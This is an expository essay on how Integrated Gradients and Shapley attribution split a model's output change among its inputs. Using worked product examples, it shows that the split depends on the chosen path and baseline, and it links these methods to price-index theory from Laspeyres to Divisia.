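# Path dependence and baseline choice in attributing a model's output to its inputs

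## The problem of splitting the change in a product

Attribution divides a change in an output among the inputs that produced it. A purchasing manager has an attribution problem when asking how much of a rise in spending came from higher prices and how much from buying more. So does a doctor who wants to know which parts of a retinal scan led a model to report disease. In both cases, the answer is one number per input, called its attribution. Each number is a share of the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at a reference input, called the baseline.

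When the output is a sum of separate terms, one per input, dividing the change among the inputs is easy, because each gets the change in its own term. This no longer works when inputs are multiplied together, even if there are only two. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a Wells Fargo study, that explaining a refused loan is straightforward if the model is additive, but not if it includes interactions, even if it is a linear model.

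### One product, two inputs

If z = x₁·x₂ and the inputs move from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the output rises by 5, from 1 to 6. Moving only x₁ raises z by 1, and moving only x₂ raises it by 2, which accounts for 3 of the 5. The other 2 appear only when both inputs move. They equal the product of the two changes, (2 − 1) × (3 − 1), and come from both inputs together.

This remainder is the interaction, the joint change minus the sum of the effects of changing each input alone from the baseline. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021), a paper on methods for decomposing economic data, gives a formula for it in terms of the four corner values, which here gives 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. The same paper describes an older practice among economists of assigning the whole interaction to one factor by assuming that the other changed first. In this example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 4 if x₁ changes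 first, but x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 2 if x₂ does.

If x₁ is a quantity and x₂ is a price, their product z is a bill. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) use the example of an advertiser's spending, which is the number of clicks times the average cost per click. Neural networks also multiply one signal by another, as in the gated neurons that *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open language models that use this kind of gated design.

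Multiplying each input's change by the slope of the output at the end point can give contributions that don't add up to the output's change. At (2, 3) the slope of z is 3 with respect to x₁ and 2 with respect to x₂, so the contributions are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 2 = 4. They total 7, but z changes by only 5. The error grows with the size of the moves. In Sun and Sundararajan's example, a firm buys a good abroad at a cost equal to amount times price times exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. The cost rises by 86, but the end-point slopes attribute a total rise of 130.5 to the three inputs.

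### Integrated Gradients

The shortcut fails because the slopes change between the baseline and the actual input. A path method instead moves from one to the other in many small steps and, at each step, credits each input with its current slope times its own small move. The path is the chosen route these steps follow through the space of inputs, and an input's attribution is the sum of its credits along that path. At each step the credits sum to the change in output over that step, so the attributions sum exactly to the total change in output. This property is called completeness, and every path method has it.

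Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed the path method that most work on neural networks now uses. Their choice of path is the straight line, along which all inputs cover the same fraction of their journey at the same time. They called the method Integrated Gradients (IG). For a model F, an input x and a baseline b, the attribution to input i is

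$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t\,(x - b)\bigr)\,dt$$

In the example, the straight line is (1 + t, 1 + 2t), with t running from 0 to 1. The slope of z with respect to x₁ is the current value of x₂, which is 1 + 2t and averages 2 over the line. x₁ moves by 1, so its attribution is 2. The slope with respect to x₂ is the current value of x₁, which is 1 + t and averages 1.5. x₂ moves by 2, so its attribution is 3, which brings the total to 5.

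Nobody solves the integral exactly for a real network. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line and recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly the output difference. In the example, their formula with 20 points gives attributions of 2.05 and 3.05, which add up to 2% more than the output difference.

The method is older than deep learning. The Aumann-Shapley rule, which dates from 1974, is the same integral with the baseline at zero. Economists who study cost sharing use it to divide the cost of a joint project among participants according to their demands.

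### Shapley attribution

A different route to a split starts from the two orders of moving. Shapley attribution switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, records how much the output changes when each input's turn comes, and averages over all possible orders. With n inputs there are n! orders, and the attribution to input i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[F(\text{after switching } i) - F(\text{just before})\bigr]$$

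The two inputs in the example can change in either order. Changing x₁ first adds 1 to the product, and changing it second adds 3, for an average of 2. Changing x₂ first adds 2, and changing it second adds 4, for an average of 3. The attributions are therefore again 2 and 3.

For a product of two inputs, both methods multiply each input's change by the average of the other input's starting and final values. This splits the interaction of 2 equally, giving 1 to each input. The methods give different results for some other functions, such as the smaller of two inputs.

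IG and Shapley attribution also query the model at different inputs. IG uses only points on the line between (1, 1) and (2, 3). Shapley attribution needs the mixed inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3), and Sundararajan and colleagues worry that a network's training data may have included nothing like these mixtures.

### Two meanings of "unique"

People who call an attribution unique may mean that only one method satisfies a stated list of axioms, which are properties they require of any acceptable method. Sundararajan and colleagues use the word this way when they prove that IG is the only path method that always gives equal shares to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), an economic study of the growth of services, also uses it this way. The study decomposes changes between 1995 and 2018 into six components. It uses Shapley attribution, "the unique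 order-free attribution" that treats the components symmetrically and sums exactly, because switching the components one at a time gives results that depend on the order. Order-free here means that the results are averaged over the orders, which does not reduce the differences between them.

The split of the change in the product x₁x₂ depends on the path and the baseline. Between (1, 1) and (2, 3), moving x₁ first gives 1 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, while the straight line gives them 2 and 3. For the sum x₁ + x₂, every path between those points gives 1 and 2, but starting from (0, 0) gives 2 and 3. The share of x₁ in a sum depends only on where x₁ started, whereas in a product it also depends on where x₂ started, which is harder to justify to someone who only wanted to know about x₁.

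Proving that only one method satisfies certain axioms does not resolve these problems, because the method's formula requires a baseline and the proof does not determine which one to use.

### Three tests of "faithful"

An attribution is faithful if it is true to what the model does. Almost everyone agrees that attributions should be faithful, but there is less agreement on how to check. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of three published faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because a list of numbers can be read as different claims about the model, so an evaluator has to decide which claim is meant before testing it. Three readings matter most for attributions.

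The weakest check requires only that the attributions add up to the total change, which is completeness. The splits 2 and 3, 1 and 4, and 100 and −95 all pass. Sarpong and Commey (2026) remark in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that any method with completeness built in passes such a check trivially.

On a stricter reading, each number should match the result of an intervention, a change that a person could actually make to the inputs. The table compares the candidates.

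| What one computes | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one input alone, starting from (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Move one input back alone, starting from (2, 3) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Move x₁ first, then x₂ | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Move x₂ first, then x₁ | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| IG or Shapley attribution | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The value of 2 for x₁ is the average effect of switching x₁ while x₂ is low and while x₂ is high, and neither switch alone changes z by 2. The rows that treat both inputs alike and use the effects of real switches miss the total by exactly the interaction, one falling below it and the other above. The rows for the two orders also use real switches, and they sum to 5, but they measure x₁ and x₂ under different conditions. So when the interaction is not zero, an attribution that treats both inputs alike cannot both satisfy completeness and match the effects of real interventions.

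Some interventions are also poor evidence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions and the model's training covered those interventions. If x₁ and x₂ always rose together in the training data, the output at (2, 1) may show little more than how the model extrapolates.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions from IG and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, with the effects of directly altering 116 features inside a language model. The attributions correlated only moderately with the size of a feature's effect, at about 0.26 to 0.28. The study found no significant match on whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

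On the third reading, the attributions should predict how the output will respond when inputs change from their current values. At (2, 3), one more unit of x₁ adds 3 to z and one more unit of x₂ adds 2. The attributions are 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, so a user who assumed that the input with the larger attribution has the larger effect would get the order backwards. Dividing each attribution by how far its input moved gives 2 and 1.5 per unit, which restores the order but still understates both effects.

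The sign of an attribution can also mislead, even without any interaction between inputs. Let f(x) = x(4 − x), with baseline 0 and input 3. Completeness forces an attribution of +3, but f is decreasing at 3, so a slightly larger x lowers the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this is a general problem for a class of methods that includes IG and SHAP.

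Whether an attribution can be both unique and faithful therefore depends on what the two words mean. If unique means singled out by axioms and faithful means that the attributions sum to 5, then 2 and 3 qualify. If faithful instead means matching interventions, the same numbers match only an average of the effects of switching an input, and if it means predicting, they are misleading. If unique means free of any choice of path and baseline, no split of the product that sums to 5 qualifies. The effects of moving one input alone come closer, since they match interventions and need no path, but they still need a baseline. The slopes at (2, 3) need neither and predict small changes, but they do not divide up the 5.

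### Who relies on the numbers

Bilodeau and colleagues list applications of IG and SHAP in clinical trials, intensive care alerts, cancer diagnosis and chemistry. In the trial they discuss, researchers read Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for patient survival. That inference is unsafe in general, because an input can have zero attribution even when the output is sensitive to it. For example, when x goes from 0 to 4 in the function x(4 − x), x gets an attribution of zero, even though the function is falling steeply at 4.

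The attributions 2 and 3 depend on the baseline (1, 1) and the rule for sharing the interaction as well as on the model, though they are commonly mistaken for facts about the model alone. With the baseline (0, 0), the same model and input give 3 and 3. Neither answer is wrong, because each measures the change from a different baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage of IG, because it specifies the question being answered. It also warns that the average state of the system, a popular baseline in geoscience, may never occur.

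In lending, misreading an attribution can cost someone money. A US lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons. Nair and colleagues proposed finding them by Shapley attribution, with an approved applicant's profile as the baseline, and naming the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case where this goes wrong. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the model's risk score together but nothing separately. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley attribution splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a lender that gives two reasons will name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the stated reasons would. If the entry for credit use was a clerical mistake,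 the stated reasons would not prompt the applicant to check it.

The sum in such a letter can be exact even if the reference is a poor choice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes this point about the same kind of attribution. Nair and colleagues illustrate their method with a favourable reference profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, since the applicant needs to know what fell short of approval. A lender that switches from one reference to the other may send the same applicant different reasons even though the model hasn't changed.

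## How the choice of path changes the split

One formula, applied along different paths, divides the same rise of 5 into 1 and 4, 3 and 2, or 2 and 3. Harrison, Horridge and Pearson (1999) used this example in *Decomposing Simulation Results with Respect to Exogenous Shocks*. They were economists at Monash University who wanted to know how much each tariff cut contributed to the result of a simulated trade deal. They suspected that their formula was too simple to be new, and the Aumann-Shapley rule had already been in print for 25 years. But none of their colleagues could name an earlier source, so they asked readers to send one.

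Suppose the inputs move from the baseline b to the actual input x while a clock t runs from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output z = F changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{dt}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$F(x) - F(b) = \sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{dt}\,dt$$

The left side depends only on the two end points, so the total is the same for every path. Each term on the right is one input's attribution, which depends on the path because different paths run through points where the model's slopes differ.

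| Path from (1, 1) to (2, 3) | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Curve x₁ = 1 + t, x₂ = 1 + 2t² | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Logarithmic path | 1.93 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Straight line (IG) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 3 | 2 | 5 |

On the curve in the second row, x₂ increases slowly at first, so much of the change in x₁ happens while x₂ is still small. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, so x₁'s attribution is the integral of 1 + 2t², which is 1.67.

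On the logarithmic path, every input grows at a constant percentage rate. Here x₁ = 2ᵗ and x₂ = 3ᵗ, so z = 6ᵗ. The attribution to x₁ is

$$\int_0^1 x_2\,\frac{dx_1}{dt}\,dt = \ln 2\int_0^1 6^t\,dt = \frac{5\ln 2}{\ln 6} \approx 1.93$$

and the same steps give x₂ an attribution of 5·ln 3/ln 6, or about 3.07. For any product of positive factors, this path divides the total change in proportion to the logarithms of the factors' growth ratios. Economists base a family of indices on it.

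Sun and Sundararajan point out that a path method's attributions depend only on the set of points the path covers, so the speed along the path doesn't matter. For example, the path x₁ = 1 + t², x₂ = 1 + 2t² follows the same straight line as before, slowly at first and then faster, and still gives attributions of 2 and 3.

### When the path does not matter

Calculus has a standard test for whether an integral along a path depends only on the end points. *Aspects of Integrability of Differential Systems and Fields* (2015), a textbook treatment, states the test for two variables. The integral of P dx₁ + Q dx₂ is the same along every path between two given points if ∂P/∂x₂ = ∂Q/∂x₁ and the region has no holes.

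For the total change, P and Q are the slopes of F with respect to x₁ and x₂. Both sides of the test then equal the mixed second derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂, so the total always passes. The attribution to x₁ is the integral of P dx₁ alone, with Q = 0, so it passes only if the mixed derivative is zero, meaning that the slope with respect to x₁ does not change with x₂. For the product x₁x₂, that slope is x₂, so the attribution fails.

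Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, proves the result for any number of inputs. The function must be twice continuously differentiable, and each input must be free to vary within its own interval whatever the others do. An input's attribution is then path-independent for all pairs of end points exactly when its partial derivative depends on that input alone. All the attributions are path-independent exactly when F is additively separable, that is,

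$$F(x) = c + \sum_i \Phi_i(x_i)$$

When a function is a sum of terms that each depend on a single input, each input's attribution is the change in its own term, whichever path is used. This holds even when the terms are nonlinear, as in x₁² + e^(x₂).

With two inputs, either both attributions depend on the path or neither does, because they share one mixed derivative. With three or more inputs, some attributions can depend on the path while others do not. In the function x₁x₂ + x₃, for example, the attribution to x₃ always equals the change in x₃, but the split between x₁ and x₂ depends on the path.

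Different paths can split a particular change the same way without doing so for all pairs of end points. For example, if only x₁ differs between the baseline and the actual input, x₁ gets the whole change on any path that holds the other inputs fixed, even when the model multiplies its inputs. Two different paths can also give the same split by coincidence.

Cheng studies ranking systems, which compare the scores of two items, so the rival item serves as the baseline and nobody has to pick one. The path still has to be chosen, and with three or more items, straight-line paths can give inconsistent attributions. Take items at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 3), with x₁x₂ as the score. Along straight lines, x₁ accounts for 1 of the difference between the first and second items and none of the difference between the second and third, but 2 of the difference between the first and third. The error for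 x₂ is equal and opposite, so the totals still add up and don't reveal the problem. For the same reason, an analyst who compares two dates directly can disagree with one who stops at a date in between.

### The gap between two paths is an area

For two inputs, there is a simple formula for how far two paths disagree. Draw x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, and suppose both inputs rise. Take two paths with the same end points, one running above the other. At any given value of x₁, the slopes with respect to x₁ on the two paths differ by the mixed derivative, added up over the vertical gap between them. Adding these differences across all values of x₁ gives Green's theorem for this case:

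$$A_1(\text{upper}) - A_1(\text{lower}) = \iint_{\text{between}} \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2$$

Here A₁ is the attribution to x₁. The attribution to x₂ differs by the same amount in the opposite direction, because the total is fixed.

The mixed derivative of a product is 1, so the gap between two paths' attributions equals the area between the paths. Moving x₁ first follows the bottom and right edges of a rectangle 1 wide and 2 high, and moving x₂ first follows the left and top edges. The rectangle's area is 2, which is the difference between x₁'s attributions of 1 and 3 on these paths. The straight line cuts the rectangle in half, so x₁ gets 2. The curve in the table has an area of 2/3 below it in the rectangle, so x₁ gets 1 + 2/3 on that path.

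This also explains why IG and Shapley attribution agree here. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) treats Shapley attribution as an average over paths along the edges. With two inputs, the two edge paths enclose equal areas on opposite sides of the straight line, so their differences from the straight-line attribution cancel when averaged. Ward and colleagues extend the argument to any sum of single-input terms and products of two inputs.

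The areas no longer cancel if the mixed derivative varies. Harrison and colleagues also consider the ratio x₁/x₂, which falls by 1/3 between the same two points. Moving x₁ first attributes +1 to x₁, and moving it second attributes +1/3, for an average of 0.67. The straight line attributes only 0.55. The mixed derivative is −1/x₂², which is largest in size near the bottom of the rectangle, so the area below the line is weighted more heavily than the area above it.

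The chain rule also applies to paths that leave the rectangle. Suppose x₂ first rises from 1 to 100, then x₁ moves from 1 to 2, and finally x₂ drops back to 3. Then x₁ gets 100 and x₂ gets 99 − 194 = −95, which still add up to 5. Harrison and colleagues call such paths perverse and exclude them by requiring that no input reverse direction. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls paths that meet this requirement monotone.

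Monotone paths limit x₁'s attribution to between 1 and 3 in the running example because they cannot leave the rectangle. Harrison and colleagues correctly conjectured that the one-at-a-time orders set the limits for every quadratic function. In a quadratic function, the slope for one input is a sum of terms that each contain at most one input. Each term involving another input has its largest or smallest effect when that other input moves entirely before or entirely after the first. Some order therefore produces the largest attribution, and another produces the smallest. The limits are wide, and any attribution between them is possible on some monotone path.

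### Three factors

In Sun and Sundararajan's purchasing example, the amount a, the price p and the exchange rate c move from (4, 1, 1) to (5, 12, 1.5), which adds 86 to the cost.

| Method | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-point gradients | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Straight line (IG) | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |
| Logarithmic path | 6.16 | 68.64 | 11.20 | 86 |
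| Amount, then price, then exchange rate | 1 | 55 | 30 | 86 |
| Exchange rate, then price, then amount | 18 | 66 | 2 | 86 |

The end-point gradients overshoot because each of them is what a factor would get if it moved last, and only one factor can move last. For instance, the amount gets 1 × 12 × 1.5 = 18, which assumes that the price and exchange rate have already risen.

IG avoids this by averaging. The slope of cost with respect to the amount is p·c, and for a product of three factors the average slope along the straight line is

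$$\frac{2p_0c_0 + 2p_1c_1 + p_0c_1 + p_1c_0}{6} = \frac{2 + 36 + 1.5 + 12}{6} \approx 8.58$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the starting and final values. The weights match those of Shapley attribution. Among the six possible orders, the amount moves first in two and last in two, and it moves between the other factors once in each direction. The amount rises by 1, so 8.58 is also its attribution.

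The two-factor rule does not extend to three factors that vary together, because the average of a product is then not the product of the averages. Multiplying each change by the averages of the other two factors gives 8.13, 61.88 and 14.63, which add up to only 84.63.

The logarithmic path splits the total of 86 in proportion to ln(5/4), ln 12 and ln 1.5, which are about 0.223, 2.485 and 0.405. They add up to ln 22.5, the logarithm of the factor by which the cost grew. The price rose twelvefold, so it gets a larger share than on the straight-line path.

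Sun and Sundararajan suggest that a firm could use such numbers to assign blame or set bonuses. In their example, the manufacturing department determines the amount and the procurement department negotiates the price. Switching from the straight line to the logarithmic path would cut manufacturing's share of the blame by 28%, even though neither the bill nor its formula changes. On any monotone path, the price gets at least 44, the amount at most 18 and the exchange rate at most 30, so the price always ranks first, but the order of the other two depends on the path.

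### Units, logarithms and zero

Modellers often replace a price with its logarithm before training a model. If u₁ = ln x₁ and u₂ = ln x₂, the function e^(u₁ + u₂) computes the same bill as x₁·x₂, but a straight line in u₁ and u₂ is the logarithmic path in x₁ and x₂. IG therefore gives 1.93 and 3.07 for the logarithmic version of the model and 2 and 3 for the original, even though both have the same starting point, end point and output everywhere.

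Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get equal attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. This requirement does not apply here because the two versions take different numbers as inputs.

Attributions along a straight line do not change when an input's units change, a property called affine scale invariance. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit keeps the line straight. It multiplies the distance the temperature moves by 1.8 and divides the slope per degree by 1.8, so the two effects cancel at every step. Moving the zero point changes neither the distance nor the slope. Sun and Sundararajan argue that this property matters because many units are conventions. Advertisers, for example, quote costs per thousand or per million views.

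Not every path has this property. In serial cost sharing, another method from economics, all inputs advance by equal amounts until each reaches its final value. In the running example, both inputs first rise to 2, and then x₂ continues alone to 3, giving attributions of 1.5 and 3.5. Recording x₂ in units half as large increases the distance it covers from 2 to 4 and changes the attributions to 1.25 and 3.75.

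When an input is converted to a new scale, IG's attributions stay the same only if the baseline is converted too, which is easy to forget when the baseline is "zero". With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 3), IG gives 3 and 3 for the product x₁x₂. Now suppose we add 1 to every recorded value of x₁ and adjust the model so that its output stays the same. If the baseline is still zero in the new numbers, it now stands for x₁ = −1. The output there is still 0, but the attributions become 4.5 and 1.5. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports this problem for image networks, where whether IG's attributions stay the same under a constant shift of the inputs depends on the reference point and the kind of shift.

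Ward and colleagues note that Shapley attributions don't change when an input is re-encoded in a way that preserves the order of its values, such as by taking logarithms. The method uses only the model's outputs for mixtures of the inputs' baseline and actual values, and those outputs are the same under either encoding.

The logarithmic path has a more basic problem, which is that it needs positive numbers. The formula for an input on this path is

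$$x_i(t) = b_i^{\,1-t}\,x_i^{\,t}$$

If bᵢ is zero, the input stays at zero until the last moment and then jumps, so it has no constant growth rate. Negative values have no real logarithm. *Water environmental stress, rebound effect, and economic growth of China's textile industry*, a study that uses a logarithmic decomposition, notes the same difficulty with zero and negative data.

Replacing zero with a small number does not solve the problem, because the attributions then depend on which small number is chosen. For the product moving to (2, 3), the logarithmic path gives attributions of about 2.89 and 3.11 from a baseline of (0.01, 0.01), but 2.04 and 3.96 from (0.01, 0.0001), though both baselines and their outputs are close to zero. On the straight line, the attributions stay within about 0.02 of 3 for both baselines. The logarithmic path is therefore ruled out for many neural networks,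 since the baselines that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest are a black image and an embedding vector of zeros (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word).

### Is there a natural path?

Harrison and colleagues propose the straight line as the natural path. They write that it is the only path along which every input changes at a constant rate, and that, like many other paths, it keeps each input between its starting and final values.

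The argument works if change is measured in amounts. If it is measured in percentages, the path with a constant rate of change is the logarithmic one. Whether the first property singles out the straight line therefore depends on how change is measured, and choosing that is much the same decision as choosing how to encode the inputs. Amounts are the obvious choice for a temperature in Celsius, since a percentage change depends on where the scale's zero is. Percentages seem at least as natural for prices and exchange rates.

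Harrison and colleagues' second argument is that the straight line is fair between the orders. For a quadratic function, it gives exactly the average of the attributions over all one-at-a-time orders. Many other functions are nearly quadratic over the range in question, so the straight line's attributions should usually fall near the middle of the possible ones. This is a good reason to prefer the straight line to an arbitrary order, but a weaker reason to prefer it to the logarithmic path, which also treats the inputs alike and gives nearly the same numbers in the running example.

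They concede that the best path probably depends on the model, or even on the particular simulation, and that their decomposition adds up correctly along any path. In the trade simulation, for instance, politics made one order of tariff cuts more plausible than the others. If events happened in a known order, following that order answers a historical question that the straight line does not.

Ward and colleagues suggest choosing the path according to which transitions are possible. Switching inputs one at a time suits a sports team, since a player is either on the team or not. It suits income or temperature less well, because they can take intermediate values. If data show how inputs tend to change together, an analyst could follow the most probable path from baseline to input. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) replaces the straight-line path with causal paths, on the grounds that most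 attribution methods ignore the strong dependencies between genes.

The path also determines which parts of a model an attribution reflects. Ward and colleagues trained a classifier made of decision trees on 600 points in two clusters, in which the two inputs usually rose together. They explained its output at 20 points using Shapley attribution and a version of IG adapted to trees, which follows a straight-line path. Both methods gave the two inputs nearly equal credit. The researchers then added up to 200 training points scattered over the whole input square, including places where one input was high and the other low, and retrained the classifier. After retraining, Shapley attribution gave the first input as much as six times the credit of the second, while the IG attributions changed far less.

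The Shapley paths run through the mixed regions, where the classifier had little training data, so the Shapley attributions changed as the classifier learned about those regions. Ward and colleagues consider this sensitivity a weakness when the data are sparse, and they recommend the straight line if no other path has a clear meaning. However, they designed the example to bring out the difference. The straight line gives more stable attributions because it avoids the mixed regions, but for the same reason, a user who cares about unusual combinations of inputs would learn little from it about how the model handles them.

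## What index-number theory says about paths and base periods

Spending on a good is its price times its quantity, so explaining a change in total spending requires dividing the change between prices and quantities. Economists have worked on this problem for almost three centuries. In *Decomposition analysis*, de Boer and Rodrigues (2019) trace the oldest price index to the French economist Dutot, who in 1738 compared current prices with those of 1515. He divided the current average price by the 1515 average and got 22. The king's income had grown only 13-fold, so Dutot concluded that Louis XV was worse off than Louis XII had been. But his answer depended on the units, because an average of raw prices changes when a merchant quotes salt by the pound instead of the ounce. Multiplying each price by the quantity bought removes that problem, but requires a choice between the old quantity and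 the new.

### Base-period and end-period weights

In 1871 Laspeyres weighted price changes by quantities from the base period, the earlier of the two dates, and in 1874 Paasche used quantities from the later date. Economists also weight quantity changes by either old or new prices. In the running example, with x₁ as the quantity and x₂ as the price, the effects are as follows.

| Effect | Laspeyres (base-period weights) | Paasche (end-period weights) |
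|---|---|---|
| Quantity, x₁ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Price, x₂ | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Sum | 3 | 7 |

As before, the effects do not add up to 5 when both are measured from the same end. They do when the quantity effect comes from one column and the price effect from the other, and the two possible pairs match the two orders of changing one input at a time. The Laspeyres quantity effect and the Paasche price effect are 1 and 4, the split when x₁ moves first. The Paasche quantity effect and the Laspeyres price effect are 3 and 2, the split when x₂ moves first.

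In 1920, Bennet proposed averaging the two, which gives 2 and 3, the same as IG and Shapley attribution. Environmental economists later used Shapley's formula for products of more than two factors, and de Boer and Rodrigues point out that this generalizes Bennet's average. They also describe how to shorten the calculation. Five factors can be changed in 120 orders, but many of these orders value a factor's change at the same mixture of old and new values of the other factors, so each factor needs only 16 different calculations.

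Official statistics usually report ratios instead of differences. With a single good, this removes the difficulty. Spending in the example grew sixfold, which is 2 × 3, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which has no interaction term. With a second good the difficulty returns, because total spending is then a sum of products.

Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, gives an example with two goods that each cost 1. Shoppers buy 10 units of the first and 100 of the second. When the first good goes on sale at half price, they buy 5,000 units of it and still buy 100 of the second. The cost of the old basket falls from 110 to 105, so the Laspeyres price index is 0.955. The new basket would have cost 5,100 at the old prices and now costs 2,600, so the Paasche index is 0.510. The measured fall in prices is therefore 4.5% or 49%,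 depending on the basket. Jumps in sales this large do happen, and Dutch researchers recorded sales of a detergent rising about a thousandfold when its price was halved.

The IMF's *Basic Index Number Theory*, a chapter of its manual on producer prices, calls the two formulas equally plausible. Irving Fisher's index is their geometric mean, which is 0.698 here.

### The Divisia index

Divisia, a French economist writing in the 1920s, let the weights change continuously. Let V be total spending and let wᵢ(t) be the share of it that goes to good i at time t. Then

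$$\frac{d\ln V}{dt} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{d\ln p_i}{dt} + \sum_i w_i\,\frac{d\ln q_i}{dt}$$

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the good's price and quantity. The first sum is the growth rate of the price index and the second that of the quantity index. Adding up the first over time gives the Divisia price index P:

$$\ln P = \int_0^T \sum_i w_i(t)\,\frac{d\ln p_i}{dt}\,dt$$

The Divisia price index is a path method. The output is the logarithm of total spending, and the path is the one that prices and quantities took between the two dates. The logarithm of the price index, ln P, is the sum of the attributions to all the prices. Completeness here means that the price index times the quantity index equals the ratio of final to initial spending.

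If all prices change before any quantities do, the integral equals the Laspeyres price index. If all quantities change first, it equals the Paasche index. Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, found that every index comparing two periods equals a line integral along some curve through the space of prices and quantities, so choosing an index formula amounts to choosing a path.

### When the history does not matter

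Suppose a household spends half its budget on food while it is poor and a tenth once it is rich, whatever food costs, and that the price of food is the only price that changes. If that price doubles while the household is poor, its Divisia price index rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 41%. If the price doubles after the household becomes rich, the index rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or 7%. Income, prices and purchases end up the same in both cases.

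The difference would disappear if the household spent the same share of its budget on food at every income. Economists call preferences homothetic when budget shares at given prices do not depend on income. Samuelson and Swamy showed in 1974 that the Divisia index is path-independent when preferences are homothetic, as Hillinger recounts in *A General Theory of Price and Quantity Aggregation and Welfare Measurement* (2002).

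A derivation in Oulton's *The effect of changes in the terms of trade on GDP* (2021) shows why. For a consumer with homothetic preferences, reaching a living standard u costs c(p)·u, where c depends only on prices. Each good's budget share then equals the percentage by which c rises when that good's price rises by 1%. The integral therefore adds up small changes in ln c, so it equals ln c at the final prices minus ln c at the initial prices, whatever path prices take between them.

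Cheng's theorem that only additively separable functions have path-independent attributions still holds. The theorem assumes that every input can vary freely, but here the consumer's preferences determine the quantities for given prices and income.

In *Total Factor Productivity*, Hulten (2001) describes a theorem he published in 1973 about the same problem in production. Growth accountants subtract the growth of a country's labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of its output, and attribute the remainder to productivity. This remainder is the growth rate of a Divisia index, and Hulten asked when that index has the same value whichever path is taken.

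His condition resembles one for adding up the slopes on a walk. Every trail between two points gives the same gain in height if and only if the slopes all belong to one hill. In growth accounting, the hill is a production function, a fixed rule that turns labour and capital into output, and wages and the cost of capital must match its slopes. In the standard case, doubling both inputs must also double output, and technical progress must raise the productivity of both inputs equally.

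Real economies are unlikely to meet these conditions. Hulten notes that a production function for a whole economy essentially requires every plant to have the same production function up to a constant multiplier. Samuelson and Swamy themselves called homothetic tastes a "Santa Claus hypothesis". Under Engel's law, the share spent on food falls as incomes rise. Oulton (2022), in *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity*, calls the evidence for this law overwhelming.

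### Logarithmic means

A statistician with data for only two dates has to assume something about the time between them. If every price and quantity grows at a constant percentage rate, which is the logarithmic path, then spending on a good also grows at a constant rate. Its average over the period is the logarithmic mean of its final value a and initial value b:

$$L(a,b) = \frac{a-b}{\ln(a/b)}$$

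The attribution to the good's price is this average times the logarithm of its price ratio. The sum of these attributions over all goods is a formula that Montgomery published in 1929. For the running example, it gives 1.93 and 3.07, the same values as the logarithmic path.

The version for ratios, the Montgomery-Vartia index, is

$$\ln P = \sum_i \frac{L(v_i^1,\,v_i^0)}{L(V^1,\,V^0)}\,\ln\frac{p_i^1}{p_i^0}$$

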